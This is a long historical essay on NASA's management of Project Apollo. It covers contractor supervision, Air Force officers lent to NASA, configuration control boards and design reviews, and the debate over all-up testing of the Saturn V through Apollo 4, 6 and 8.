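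Marshall had to intervene because it held the contract. When the launch team wanted something from Douglas's crew in Florida, the crew passed the request to its home office in California, which passed it to Marshall in Huntsville. While preparing for the first two-stage Saturn I launch, Douglas questioned whether the launch team had the right to reject its work. Douglas gave way after Colonel Lee James, the project manager at Marshall, told the company's management that the launch team had that right.

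This route did not include headquarters, which might learn of a problem at a review meeting. At one such meeting, Shea discovered that the Saturn V's main engine, the F-1, had unstable combustion and that Marshall had ignored an offer of help from NASA's leading propulsion laboratory. Panels of engineers from the centers handled problems that involved more than one center, and by 1963 there were seven panels and ten other coordinating groups. If a panel could not agree, the three center directors decided. Von Braun disliked this arrangement because the directors sometimes passed over the best solution in search of a compromise. In May 1963 he and Shea worked out a review board that would include headquarters.

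Suppose that two years later a test went wrong at Douglas's plant. NASA's resident manager there would tell the project manager in Huntsville, whom he spoke to every day, and the test office in Huntsville could telephone its counterpart in Washington. The project manager would report to Rudolph, and Rudolph and von Braun would answer for the problem at Mueller's monthly council. If the remedy affected the spacecraft or the launch pad, it would go to a panel and, if the panel could not agree, to the review board, which the Apollo program director in Washington now chaired. If the problem arose in Florida, the launch center could deal with Douglas directly, because it had had contract authority over work there since August 1964.

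When a company itself was the obstacle, Mueller could turn to a group of the contractors' chief executives, whom he took around the centers and plants. American Spacecraft's *Summing Up* notes that NASA's leaders brought the most stubborn problems to meetings like these because company presidents could apply the pressure and resources to fix them. Mueller said later that Apollo would not have succeeded without the group. He created it, so he may have given it too much credit, but a company president could move engineers to Apollo faster than a NASA project manager could get them moved by writing to him.

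NASA also tracked hardware by computer. Technicians at the plants recorded their progress on cards and tapes, and a system called PERT used these records to track 90,000 events and show how a delay in one place would affect the others. In 1964 von Braun called it the best source on the status of hardware. But it failed to reveal a problem with parts for a test version of Boeing's first stage, it was very expensive, and NASA phased it out at about the time of the first Saturn V launch in 1967. R. G. Smith, who later held Rudolph's job, said that people could manipulate it "to avoid exposure of real problems". Hiding problems is harder in a daily conversation with someone who knows the work.

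### Project 55

Phillips reported for duty in January 1964 as deputy director, as Air & Space Forces Magazine announced at the time, while Mueller himself acted as director. Phillips became director nine months later, although Schriever had made that title a condition of releasing him. Phillips judged that NASA was highly professional technically but had "almost no management capability", and he asked Schriever for more Air Force officers to fill posts in program control and configuration management. Schriever wanted a more detailed request, so Phillips drew up a list of fifty-five positions, and the effort became known as Project 55.

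It's uncertain how many of the positions the Air Force filled. U.S. Space Force says Phillips placed officers in all fifty-five. American Spacecraft says the Air Force transferred forty-two officers in the autumn of 1964, a dozen of them to Marshall and the others to Houston, the launch center and Mueller's office. Phillips had also brought about twenty officers with him, and some of them may have held posts on the list, which would account for most of the gap.

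Schriever did not like losing good managers, but the Air Force would benefit from what its officers learned about manned flight at NASA. It was developing its own manned spacecraft, the Dyna-Soar, and planning an orbiting laboratory. In a passage that NASA (2013) reprinted, Johnson credits Mueller with forcing the centers to strengthen project management, introduce systems engineering, do more ground testing and report more to headquarters. He credits Phillips with bringing in configuration management and project reviews.

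Borrowing these officers worked better than hiring General Electric. They held government posts inside NASA's offices, they did not work for a competitor of the companies they checked, and many of them had run similar contracts before. The Air Force had trained them over years of missile development, including many failures, and lent them to NASA on request.

### Von Braun's "dirty hands"

The newcomers were experts in managing contractors. Von Braun thought that a government center also had to do its own engineering, because people who never built anything would lose the ability to judge contractors' work. He said his technical staff must "keep their hands dirty and actively work on in-house projects", which he called the best preparation for evaluating contractors' proposals and standards.

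The belief came from the group's history. Its senior members had developed rockets in Germany during the war and then for the US Army, which followed the arsenal tradition of doing most research and development in government shops. Marshall built the first stages of the early Saturn I rockets in its own shops in Huntsville. In the spring of 1963 the office that managed the Saturn program had only 154 people, while Marshall's nine technical divisions, or laboratories, had several hundred each. Von Braun and the laboratory chiefs made most technical decisions together.

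The Saturn V was far too large for Marshall to build alone. In 1962 von Braun put the project offices in charge of the work and told the laboratories to support them, in a memorandum that one colleague remembered as "painful" for him. On September 1, 1963, Marshall split into two divisions of equal authority. Research and Development Operations kept the laboratories, while Industrial Operations managed the contractors and took over responsibility for the engines from the laboratories. The first two heads of Industrial Operations came from outside Marshall, Robert Young from the rocket company Aerojet and then General Edmund O'Connor from the Air Force. The first Saturn I with a first stage built by Chrysler flew in early 1965.

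By the mid-1960s, Marshall had given up much of its manufacturing but kept its laboratories, along with selected projects to keep them in practice. In July 1964, a weld on Douglas's third stage for the Saturn V failed during testing, and the rupture destroyed the test stage. Marshall made Douglas use a hotter welding method in certain areas and approved the company's revised inspection procedures. Marshall's engineers reported better reliability afterward. An office of contract managers could have ordered an investigation, but it would have had trouble specifying how Douglas should weld. In 1967, von Braun read a weekly note about engine tests and worked out in the margin that a fuel tank in the second stage could run at two pounds per square inch less pressure. He asked what the people responsible were doing about it.

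The success of the Air Force's missile program is the obvious evidence against him. Minuteman relied on experts hired under contract, so a government can evidently get good technical judgment without building anything itself. But the same arrangement had caused years of quarreling in the missile program, and NASA could not make it work with General Electric. Boeing and Douglas had objected to General Electric because it was a competitor, and they could not make that objection to a government laboratory.

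Another objection is that engineers who do hands-on work find it hard to leave other people's work alone. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, warned that experts "become beguiled by intriguing technological problems" and pursue more performance than a design needs. The laboratories also interfered with Marshall's own managers. In 1964 von Braun and Rees assured headquarters that the stage manager was the contractor's only contact. One of the Saturn V managers wrote on the minutes, "Wouldn't it be good if this were so!" Settling who was in charge took several months and a detailed directive from von Braun.

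In late 1963 Shea, who by then managed the Apollo spacecraft in Houston, put specialists from the engineering shops in charge of one subsystem each, from design through manufacture and testing. They were responsible for its cost, schedule and reliability as well as its engineering, which gave them a reason to resist unnecessary improvements.

Johnson points out that cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts oblige a government to keep a staff large enough to monitor its contractors. NASA's laboratories could tell whether a weld was sound, but the agency also needed people who could recognize that the company was badly organized.

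### NASA's people at the plants

Marshall kept a resident manager at each major contractor's plant, with a small staff of engineers and contract specialists. He spoke with the project manager in Huntsville every day and could make some decisions on the spot, including commitments for other Marshall offices, so the contractor did not always have to wait for an answer from Huntsville. Having him there also meant that Marshall did not have to rely only on the contractor's account of the work.

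NASA called this close supervision "contractor penetration", and it extended to how companies organized themselves. In 1963 Marshall decided that Douglas's management was causing much of the trouble with the Saturn V's third stage. The company's test site at Sacramento answered to several divisions, so nobody there could coordinate a major test. "We forced Douglas to reorganize Sacramento into a separate entity," James told a NASA review in 1964. The site then reported to the company's top management, and Marshall helped choose its new director. Marshall also strengthened its resident office at Douglas. More than ninety people applied to run the office, and the person chosen took a pay cut of $8,500.

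Contractors complained about this because many thought they should be free to carry out a contract once they had signed it. One senior executive remembered the Air Force fondly because it was "not in your pants all the time." Rees answered that looser supervision had not always worked for Marshall, and he claimed that the contractors' resentment faded early in the program as they saw the benefits. Rees was not a neutral witness, but his claim is more believable because Marshall's pressure was heaviest at the start and eased once a company was producing reliably. James said that after the first stage had shipped, he could trust Douglas with the ones that followed.

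Even a strong resident manager could not approve every change himself. If Douglas proposed a change that affected only its own stage, the proposal could go to a change board at Marshall, but any change that affected another company's hardware or another center's work had to go to a higher level.

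## Configuration control of the contractors' designs

In May 1964 Phillips issued NASA's *Apollo configuration management manual*, which set out in about 330 pages who could approve a design change and how. According to *Moonport*, a history of Apollo's launch facilities, he based it on Air Force procedures. The Air Force had adopted change control after test missiles failed because they did not match their drawings. Apollo had more parts than a missile and more companies making them, and three NASA centers supervised the work.

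NASA's *Apollo Configuration Management Manual* (1970) describes the final form of the system. By then the agency had cut its requirements to a minimum and added rules for computer programs and audits, so some details may differ from those of 1964.

### From specification to hardware

NASA controlled designs at the level of the contract end item, a product it formally accepted from a company, such as a rocket stage or a spacecraft module. The company managed the parts inside, as long as its records linked its engineering to what its factory built. NASA preferred large end items because they cost less to administer.

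Each end item began with a specification of what it had to do. This had to agree with the center's specification for its project, which had to agree with headquarters' specification for the whole program. An approved specification served as a baseline, the description against which NASA judged every later change. There were three baselines:

- The program requirements baseline covered what Apollo as a whole had to achieve, including its cost and schedule.
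- The design requirements baseline covered what a particular end item had to do.
- The product baseline covered the item as the company had built it.

NASA froze Apollo's designs one stage or module at a time, setting a baseline for each as it matured. From then on, the configuration of an item was its baseline plus every change that NASA had approved and the contractor had built in. If the item failed, an engineer could look up which configuration had flown.

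A proposed change went through these steps:

1. An engineer writes an engineering change proposal.
2. The company's own board reviews it and, if the change needs NASA's approval, sends it to the center.
3. Specialists at the center work out its effect on performance, connecting hardware, cost, schedule, spare parts and the contract.
4. The chairman of the center's board approves the proposal, rejects it or defers it for more study.
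5. The board issues a written directive, which also covers the tools, training equipment and manuals that have to change.
6. The contracting officer amends the contract, which gives the company authority to make the change.
7. The company revises its drawings and alters the hardware, while the center records the planned and actual dates.
8. Inspectors compare the hardware with the documents.

The contract amendment barred contractors from building things nobody had officially ordered, which missile contractors had been able to do. A NASA engineer could still persuade a company that a change was a good idea, but the company could not make the change until the board and the contracting officer had acted. Managers could also use the two dates in the center's records to check whether anyone had carried out the board's decision.

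The center's program manager appointed each board's chairman, who chose the other members and had the authority to decide without a vote, so one identifiable person answered for each decision. NASA instructed the boards to keep changes to a minimum. They were to approve a change only if it removed a safety hazard or an item needed it to meet its official performance requirements, not simply because it improved the design. A proposal that would save a lot of money without harming safety, performance or schedule also deserved serious attention.

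### Which board decided

Apollo's configuration control had six levels, each with its own criteria for passing a change up to the next. The most important boards were those of the contractors, the module managers in Houston, the centers and headquarters.

| Board | Who ran it | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The company | Minor changes, known as Class II, and which proposals to send to NASA |
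| Level III, in Houston | The manager for the command and service modules, for the lunar module, or for experiments and government-supplied equipment | Changes to that hardware that did not have to go higher |
| Level II | A chairman appointed by the center's Apollo program manager | Changes to the center's project specifications and end items, after consulting other centers whose hardware they affected |
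| Level I | The Apollo program director in Washington, or his representative | Changes to the program specification, launch dates, major milestones, quantities of hardware and experiments carried in flight, and contract changes large enough to need headquarters' approval |

A company could make Class II changes without asking a NASA board, but the center had to make sure the changes were adequately controlled. This left the smallest decisions with the people who knew the hardware best. It also meant NASA depended on the company to classify its changes honestly.

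Some decisions went to the top, including the lunar module's weight limit. Headquarters set the maximum weights for the rocket stages and spacecraft modules because a heavier lander used up lifting power that another part of the vehicle might need. According to *Searching for Order*, a chapter of the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*, the lander was gaining weight quickly in early 1965, and Shea, in Houston, had to persuade Mueller to raise the limit to 14,850 kilograms that May.

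These rules describe how NASA meant its organization to work. The management appendix to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967) relies on similar documents and does not try to establish how people at the different levels actually worked together.

### Interface documents

A specification defined what one company had to build. Where two companies' hardware met, NASA used an interface control document, which neither company could change alone. For example, Douglas supplied the Saturn V's third stage, and IBM supplied the instrument unit on top of it. In October 1965, Marshall issued an interface document covering where the two joined.

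Such a document could describe how parts fitted together, the loads, electrical signals, heat and vibration that passed between them, and the order in which crews assembled or tested them. NASA then wrote these requirements into each side's specifications and imposed them through the contracts. If Douglas had wanted to move a connector that IBM's hardware plugged into, it would have needed more than its own stage manager's approval, because IBM had agreed to build to the old position.

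Interfaces between centers needed a further agreement. Houston was responsible for the command module, for instance, while Kennedy was responsible for the mobile service structure, the movable tower from which technicians worked on the module at the pad. By 1967 eight panels of engineers, with twenty-four sub-panels, handled such interfaces. NASA's *Apollo Inter-Center ICD Management Procedure* (1969) set out how an interface control document (ICD) moved from a panel to the boards. Any center, contractor or individual could propose an ICD, but the panel had to confirm that it was necessary, draft it and sign it. The panel's draft then went to the program offices of the centers involved, which had fifteen working days to get a decision or send it back.

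Each center's board had to issue its own directive, and the document carried the number of every directive. If one board approved and the other refused, the Level I board in Washington decided. A center's board could not rewrite the document. It had to send the document back to the panel with instructions, so that the engineers who understood both sides made the correction.

At Kennedy, the board also sent a "request for impact" around the center, asking what a proposal would cost and when the operations and maintenance groups would need the modification. The documents went to a central repository in Huntsville, which issued a monthly log of them. NASA allowed no more than six outstanding amendments to any document before someone had to issue a revised version, presumably because an engineer working from a drawing and a dozen separate amendments was likely to miss one.

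### The six reviews

The boards dealt with changes as they came up, while formal reviews examined a whole design or vehicle at fixed points in its development. In August 1965 Mueller and Phillips identified six of these reviews as Apollo's main checkpoints.

| Review | What NASA examined | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | The basic design, while detailed design was under way | Agreement to the company's approach |
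| Critical design review | Specifications and engineering drawings | Release of the drawings for manufacture |
| First article configuration inspection | Whether the hardware matched its drawings and specifications, and whether its acceptance tests were valid | Acceptance of the item as the pattern for later ones |
| Certification of flight worthiness | Whether a stage or module was complete and qualified for flight | The certificate for that stage or module |
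| Design certification review | The safety and maturity of the whole design, including the launch complex and mission control | Authority to fly a crew in a new configuration |
| Flight readiness review | The hardware and facilities for one particular flight | Permission to begin the mission |

At a critical design review, company engineers went through the specification and showed how the design met it. A review could also reveal NASA's failures as well as the contractor's. North American's review for the Block II command module, the version for lunar missions, took three weeks in November 1965. Alan Kehlet, the company's project manager for Block II, told the NASA officials that a test vehicle was about four weeks behind schedule, mainly because engineers were having trouble deciding where to run some of the wiring. The circuit diagrams they needed had come out late because somebody had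 not defined a system. Kehlet blamed both NASA and his own company's project office for that.

The first article inspection established that the company had built an item according to its documents and that the item corresponded to one that had passed its qualification tests, but not that the item would work. For inspection, NASA chose the first item that all later ones were meant to copy, and it could repeat the inspection if the design changed significantly.

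At the design certification review, Mueller and the three center directors sat as a board. According to NASA's management account for the Apollo 13 inquiry, all of them had to sign a certificate before a crew could fly in a new configuration. Mueller had tried the idea on the first manned Gemini flight and made it permanent because he liked the results. The flight readiness review eventually became several reviews. Kennedy Space Center's *Apollo Program Management* (1968) lists among its abbreviations separate flight readiness reviews for the program director and the mission director, as well as a launch readiness review.

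A refusal caused much less disruption at an early review than at a late one. Before manufacture, the company might only have to redraw part of the design. By the flight readiness review, every stage was finished, and an objection could delay the launch.

### Changing the rendezvous radar

After a landing, the lunar module had to find the command module in lunar orbit and join it. NASA had planned to use radar on both craft. In February 1965 Shea's board in Houston removed the radar from North American's command module. If the astronaut who had stayed in orbit had to carry out the rendezvous himself, he would use optical instruments and measure the distance over the radio link between the two craft. The board also added flashing lights to Grumman's lunar module to help him see it, so one decision changed both contractors' designs.

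In March, Cline Frasier of Houston's guidance and control division proposed taking the radar out of the lander as well. He wanted to replace it with a star tracker and a hand-held sextant in the lander and a strobe light on the command module, which would save 40 kilograms and $30 million.

The Apollo office hesitated to approve this and decided to develop both systems. In April it told Grumman to design the lander to carry either one and to slow RCA's work on the radar. William Lee, in Shea's own office, protested that the delay would force NASA to fly the first two landers in Earth orbit without radar. He also thought that slowing the work made sense only if NASA expected to cancel the radar, in which case it was deliberately wasting money. He wrote that he could "find no middle ground" between pursuing the radar properly and dropping it.

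In August Houston amended its contract with AC Electronics to include the tracker. Grumman complained but kept its design flexible. In October Donald Slayton, who represented the astronauts as head of flight crew operations, objected that the tracker was poor at measuring distance and closing speed, and that nobody had much experience with it. He said that if NASA had to choose at once, it should choose the radar. At the end of the year, Mueller, Shea and Robert Duncan of Houston arranged a competition between the two systems, which they called the "rendezvous sensor olympics", for the spring of 1966. The landers that went to the Moon carried the radar.

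The procedure worked well for the command module's radar. When managers used it for the lander's radar, they learned about the weight, the cost, the schedule and the crew's objections, but they could not learn from it whether the tracker would work. They paid for two systems while they found out, which must have used up some of the $30 million that Frasier hoped to save.

### George Low's board

George Low became manager of the spacecraft program after the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967, and he ran its configuration control board himself. In his chapter of NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, he counted 90 meetings between 1967 and 1969. The board considered 1,697 changes, about 19 per meeting, and approved 1,341 (79 percent).

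That rate may reflect the kinds of proposals that reached the board rather than leniency. Companies and lower boards had already rejected some proposals, and J. Thomas Markley, who ran program control in Houston, had told engineers in 1965 to propose only changes that corrected flaws. After the fire, NASA also needed to make many changes for safety. The board still turned down or put off 356 proposals.

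An approved change also made work for people who had not proposed it. By August 1968 technicians at Kennedy had to make so many changes to hardware already in Florida that Phillips thought the changes endangered the program's main objectives. He began a weekly review of every change that added to the normal checkout work there and told the boards in Houston and Huntsville to approve only mandatory changes. This is some evidence that the boards had been approving too many.

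NASA extended configuration control to computer programs, which changed more often than hardware. Engineers designed many systems so that they could make expected changes in the program rather than the hardware. Programs also ran to tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, and NASA regarded errors in anything that long as inevitable. An inspector could measure a fuel tank against its drawing but could not judge a program by looking at its deck of punched cards. NASA therefore required extensive tests under conditions close to real operation. It had no equivalent for programs of the military standards for manufacturing hardware.

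A separate board controlled the flight software. *What is LUMINARY 1A?* (Cherry, January 1969) reports the results of the board's twenty-eighth meeting, which dealt with the lunar module's program for the first landing. The board refused some changes and approved others, and the approved changes delayed the program's release from March 15 to March 19.

Low wanted similar control over the astronauts' procedures. In a memorandum that August, Low (1969) argued that the crew's procedures and onboard data were as important as the flight hardware, and that a board should consider any change to them before it was made. The board could meet daily by telephone if necessary.

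### The dispute over paperwork

The engineers objected that configuration control was slow paperwork and stifled design. The best evidence that it was slow comes from the launch center. Kennedy had difficulty fitting Phillips's system onto work already in progress, and Kennedy's program manager, Rocco Petrone, did not announce plans to adopt it until September 1965, sixteen months after the manual appeared. By 1968 Kennedy had a worrying backlog of unapproved interface documents. Boeing investigated in May and found that the documents contained extraneous material and that the complicated processing wasted time.

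Boeing had an interest in reducing this paperwork because it had to deal with it. But Kennedy evidently accepted the criticism, because it overhauled its procedures over the next six months. It cleared the backlog before the first manned Apollo flight in October 1968, which suggests much of the delay had been unnecessary.

There is less evidence that the system stifled design. In 1965 Shea complained that engineers who had to make one change were using the opportunity to add others. When he visited Honeywell that May, he found that half of the stabilization and control circuitry for the Block II command module was new and another 30 percent was slightly modified. He thought many, but not all, of these changes were justified.

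Change control evidently did not prevent Grumman from making a major redesign when it had a good reason. The lander's design was 95 percent complete when the company began its main campaign to reduce weight, and engineers had to go back over drawings that NASA had already approved. By the end of 1965, they had removed 1,100 kilograms, including 50 kilograms from replacing rigid heat shields with thin foil blankets.

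Johnson replies to the objection that change control let managers see how an engineering decision would affect cost and schedule. In a passage from *The Secret of Apollo* quoted in NASA's *ASK Bookshelf*, he describes the same sequence as in the missile program, where engineers developed the methods and managers then added these requirements. If he is right, the quarrel was less about whether to control changes than about the extra information managers wanted.

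Von Braun's views fit this account. In 1962, two years before Phillips's manual, he called a project's agreed schedules its "holy gospel", according to *The Saturn Management Concept* (Bilstein, 1974). He thought a serious departure from the plan usually meant a problem with the engineering or the resources behind it. Johnson also cites the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which learned from trouble with its Ranger and Surveyor spacecraft that it needed better change control, and then did well with Mariner. The laboratory had also gained experience by then, which weakens Mariner's success as evidence for change control.

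Cherry's memorandum supports Johnson more directly, because it gave everyone two months' notice that the approved changes would delay the software by four days. Grumman's weight campaign shows why managers wanted this kind of information. Many of the lighter parts were fragile and took a long time to machine. Arnold Whitaker told a program management meeting about a man from manufacturing who had come in with a cardboard box, said, "I'll show you why everything's late," and dumped out a pile of thin, complicated fittings.

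Knowing what a change would cost did not give managers control of the schedule. Shea had a board to review changes and a published plan by early 1965, but the spacecraft kept getting heavier and later. That April, North American had finished only 526 of nearly 4,000 engineering drawings for the Block II command module. The board's power to refuse changes to finished drawings could not make the company produce the rest any faster.

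## All-up testing of the Saturn V

Mueller could do little to speed up contractors' drawings, but he could change how many test flights NASA made before it put a crew on the Saturn V. When he arrived in September 1963, NASA planned to test the rocket one stage at a time, as it had tested the Saturn I. Under Holmes's plan, the first launch, in March 1966, would have a live first stage with dummy stages above it. The second, that July, would add a live second stage, and the third would add a live third stage. *Original Apollo Saturn V Test Program*, an online forum post, puts the first crew on the seventh rocket. This is weak evidence, but Mueller's proposed schedule of October 1963 also put the first crew on the seventh.

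This plan was too slow. Disher and Tischler, the two veterans who had put the chances of a landing by 1970 at one in ten, briefed Mueller on September 28. According to *Project Apollo*, a collection of the program's documents, they expected the first landing attempt around late 1971, but had only about 50 percent confidence in that date. They assumed a ceiling of $3 billion a year on development from fiscal year 1966, at most four crewed flights a year, and two scheduled flights to accomplish each mission.

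They also calculated that an extra $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion over three years might bring the landing forward by one to two years and even lower the total cost. But only a two-year gain would have met Kennedy's deadline, and Webb had just refused Holmes a much smaller sum. Mueller took the two men to brief Seamans, who asked for all copies to be withdrawn.

### The October decision

On October 29, Mueller told the Management Council that he wanted to minimize "dead-end" testing. He meant tests of components or systems that would need major modification before they could fly operationally, such as a rocket with dummy upper stages. He wanted NASA to fly complete, or "all-up", systems as much as possible instead. He also asked for complete systems to be delivered to Florida, so that launch crews would do less rebuilding, and for schedules to include delivery dates as well as launch dates.

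Mueller then gave the orders in an October 31 memo to the three center directors, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963). The first Saturn V and the first Saturn IB, a smaller rocket for flights in Earth orbit, were to fly with every stage live and a complete spacecraft for the mission. The first two Saturn Vs would also send the spacecraft back into the atmosphere at the speed of a return from the Moon. Mueller asked the directors for their assessment by November 11 and wanted an official schedule by November 25.

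| Saturn V launch | Stepwise plan | Mueller's proposed schedule | What NASA flew |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | March 1966, first stage live | January 1967, all stages live | November 1967, all stages live |
| Second | July 1966, first two stages live | April 1967, all stages live | April 1968, all stages live |
| Third | All stages live | July 1967, no crew | December 1968, crew to lunar orbit |
| Sixth | No crew | February 1968, no crew | July 1969, first landing |

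Mueller's first launch came ten months later than Holmes's but tested much more. His schedule still showed the first crew on the seventh Saturn V. In the same memo, however, he told the centers to plan for a crew after two successful flights, so the third could carry one.

### Counting the flights

Engineers learn nothing about how a stage performs from a flight that carries a dummy in its place. Three launches under the stepwise plan would fly six live stages (three first stages, two second stages and one third stage) and only one complete rocket. Three all-up launches would fly nine live stages and three complete rockets.

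Mueller's plan moved the first crew from the seventh Saturn V to the third, but eliminating dummy stages accounts for only half of that four-rocket reduction. Because its first two launches carry dummies, the stepwise plan needs two more uncrewed launches than the all-up plan, however many complete, successful flights NASA requires before it risks a crew. If NASA requires two, as in Mueller's memo, the crew flies on the fifth rocket under the stepwise plan and on the third under his. A crew on the seventh rocket implies that the old plan allowed for four complete flights. Mueller got the other half of the reduction by accepting two complete flights instead of four.

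An all-up launch is more likely to fail than one with dummy upper stages. If each of three new stages has an 80 percent chance of working the first time, the chance that all three work is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. But the first stage has the same 80 percent chance in either launch, and if it works in the all-up launch, the engineers can test the second stage on the same flight. So they learn at least as much from an all-up launch, provided they can work out what went wrong, but the hardware they lose in a failure is more expensive.

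### Von Braun's objection

According to NASA's history *Stages to Saturn*, one member of von Braun's senior staff in Huntsville recalled the reaction to the memo as "one of shock and incredulity", and another could not remember anybody who thought the idea would work. The staff had fired dozens of V-2 test rockets before that missile became operational, and many remembered the early failures of its American successors. Some worried particularly about the second stage, whose five engines burned liquid hydrogen.

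In his chapter of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, von Braun writes that rocket engineers had learned the hard way not to make more than one major change between flights. The rule makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, because engineers can look first at what changed. They may not know where to start if a rocket breaks up and all its stages are new.

Mueller answered that dummy stages would make the test unrealistic. Engineers would have filled them with water, which takes up much less room than the same weight of liquid hydrogen, so the test rocket would have been much shorter than the real one. Air would have flowed around it differently, and it would have bent differently in flight. Engineers could have kept the right shape by filling full-sized tanks with liquid hydrogen, but then they might as well have burned it in a working stage. Von Braun calls this reasoning "impeccable".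 His deputy, Rees, gave more weight to the time saved, since launch crews would otherwise have had to reconfigure the pad for each version of the rocket.

Von Braun's account, written after the Moon landing, is unreliable in places. He dates Mueller's proposal to 1964 and remembers the old plan as requiring at least ten uncrewed flights. He was more cautious at the time, replying on November 8, 1963, that there was no fundamental reason not to fly all-up on the first launch, but asking for a "fall back" position in case of trouble. He also exaggerated when he told Mueller by telephone that his team was "solidly behind" the idea. Mueller's rank may have influenced him, since the center directors had begun reporting to Mueller a week earlier. Dieter Grau, who ran quality control at Marshall, thought that neither side could prove its case and that von Braun had decided to share the risk with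 Mueller.

Rudolph, the Saturn V manager, was still objecting in December. Mueller had seen all-up testing work on Air Force missiles, so Rudolph showed him models of the solid-fueled Minuteman and the Saturn V side by side and explained how much more complicated the huge liquid-fueled rocket was. "So what?" Mueller replied. Rudolph was right about the difference, but the Air Force had also used all-up testing on the Titan II, which burned liquid propellants. Neither missile used liquid hydrogen, though, so the worry about the second stage remained.

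### Ground tests and instruments

NASA could accept the risk of all-up testing only because it tested so much on the ground. Marshall built a stand that could hold down the entire first stage while all five engines fired. Engineers fired each of these engines for an average of 650 seconds before launch, compared with about 150 seconds in flight. They used simulators to see how the rocket would respond to high winds or the loss of an engine, and in 1966 they rehearsed procedures at the launch pad with a full-sized test vehicle. The third stage had already flown on the Saturn IB, so only the first two stages were new to flight.

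According to von Braun, engineers tested parts under conditions somewhat harsher than they expected in flight and gave each one a reliability figure, such as 0.9999998. The product of these figures had to be at least 0.99 for the whole rocket. A rocket with 50,000 parts rated at 0.9999998 would just meet that target. A part with that rating fails once in five million uses, and NASA could hardly have run enough trials to observe such a rate directly, so the figure must have depended partly on calculation and on the assumption that the ground tests resembled flight.

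Instruments helped to answer von Braun's objection to changing several things at once, because engineers with enough measurements can tell which new part failed. The first Saturn V made about 2,862 measurements in flight. The rocket and spacecraft could send the equivalent of 300 printed pages of data a second, compared with one during Mercury.

The first flight also carried no crew. The rocket cost about $135 million and its spacecraft another $45 million, so a failure would have been expensive and embarrassing but would have killed no astronauts. The damage from a failed test of a complete AI model might not be limited in this way.

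### Apollo 4

The first Saturn V flew on Apollo 4. In March 1967, the mission's managers had a list of 1,200 problems, which they planned to clear at 80 a day. In June, technicians had to take the assembled rocket apart because of flawed welds in the second stage. A practice countdown that should have taken about a week took three weeks.

The launch on November 9, 1967, was ten months behind Mueller's schedule. The first stage performed as planned, and the second shut down about 3.5 seconds late. After two orbits, the third stage restarted its engine, as it would have to do to send a crew to the Moon, and the spacecraft survived reentry. Von Braun told Rudolph that he had not thought such a flawless flight possible on the first try.

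Most of the problems on the list had turned up on the ground, which suggests that the ground tests were effective. But a single success did not show that they had found every serious problem.

### Apollo 6

The second Saturn V launched on April 4, 1968, as Apollo 6. About two minutes into the flight, the rocket shook lengthwise five times a second for less than ten seconds, which engineers call the "pogo" effect. About four and a half minutes after the second stage lit, one of its five engines lost thrust and shut down, and a healthy one stopped a second later. The remaining three burned longer than planned, and the third stage carried the spacecraft into a lopsided orbit. The third stage later failed to restart when controllers ordered it to.

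The spacecraft returned intact, and von Braun said that a crew would have survived. He added, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon."

Engineers from Marshall and Rocketdyne, which built the engines, used the temperature readings to trace the first shutdown to a broken fuel line to the engine's igniter. The automatic system had sent signals to close that engine's fuel and oxygen valves, but the oxygen valve signal went to the healthy engine. A similar line had failed on the third stage.

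The engineers could not at first explain why the lines broke, because on the ground the lines had survived higher pressures, flow rates and vibration than they would meet in flight. The engineers then ran liquid hydrogen through eight of them in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. Each line had a flexible, accordion-like section covered in metal braid. On the ground, the cold hydrogen liquefied the air trapped under the braid, and this liquid damped the vibration. In space there was no air to liquefy, so the metal shook until it broke.

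This failure is the best evidence of the risk in all-up testing. By cutting the number of flights, Mueller had made the program rely more on ground tests, and the air in a test building had hidden a fault that could stop an engine. But stepwise testing would probably not have found it any sooner. Apollo 4 had flown without revealing it, and the old plan would have flown only one live second stage in the first two launches. The instruments also let engineers tell apart several failures on one flight, a task that von Braun's rule was meant to make easier.

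The pogo had a simpler cause. The engines naturally vibrated at about 5.5 cycles a second, and the natural vibration of the rocket's structure approached that rate as its tanks emptied. Engineers put pockets of helium gas in the oxygen lines to act as shock absorbers. They also replaced the flexible sections of the igniter lines with bends in the pipe. Both fixes passed full ground firings in August 1968.

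### A crew on the third Saturn V

Phillips had told the center directors that the third Saturn V would carry a crew if Apollo 6 succeeded. Gilruth had wanted a third uncrewed launch even before Apollo 6 failed. Yet on April 24, less than three weeks after that flight, Phillips recommended preparing the next rocket for a crew, with the option of flying it without one.

At that point the plan was to test the lunar module in Earth orbit. By August the module was so late that the flight seemed likely to slip to February or March 1969, so Low proposed sending the crew to orbit the Moon without it. He raised the idea with Gilruth on the morning of August 9, and that afternoon they discussed it in Huntsville with von Braun, Phillips and Debus. At a meeting in Washington on August 14, Thomas Paine, Webb's deputy, asked if anyone objected, and nobody did. Von Braun said that once NASA had decided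 to put people on the rocket, it made no difference to the rocket how far they went.

Webb and Mueller were at a conference in Vienna. Mueller was cool to the idea at first because Apollo 7, the first crewed flight of the redesigned command module, had not yet flown. Webb was shocked, according to Low's notes. Landis writes that Webb thought Phillips and Low were putting the whole program at risk, and agrees that Webb had a point. Webb authorized preparations for a December flight in Earth orbit and postponed the decision about a lunar flight until after Apollo 7. Meanwhile, Phillips's people prepared for the lunar mission. Apollo 7 succeeded in October, and on November 18 Paine, who had become acting administrator after Webb left NASA, approved the lunar flight. Apollo 8 launched on December 21, and its crew orbited the Moon on Christmas Eve.

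NASA departed from Mueller's own 1963 rule by sending a crew after only one successful flight, when the rule called for two. Neither the pogo remedy nor the new igniter lines had ever flown on a Saturn V, and the last ground firing of the pogo remedy took place three days before launch. Grau had been uneasy in the autumn even though the contractors were close to agreeing that the rocket was ready. Von Braun gave Grau extra weeks to check it again, and Grau's laboratories found many small mistakes, which is another argument for in-house competence.

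Even two successful flights would have been weak evidence of reliability. A rocket that fails three times in ten will still succeed twice in a row 49 percent of the time, and four times in a row 24 percent of the time. The old plan's four complete flights would therefore have been better evidence, but they could not have established the 99 percent reliability that von Braun wanted, so NASA needed the ground tests under both plans. It went on to launch ten crews on Saturn Vs without losing one, but it did not yet have that record in 1968.

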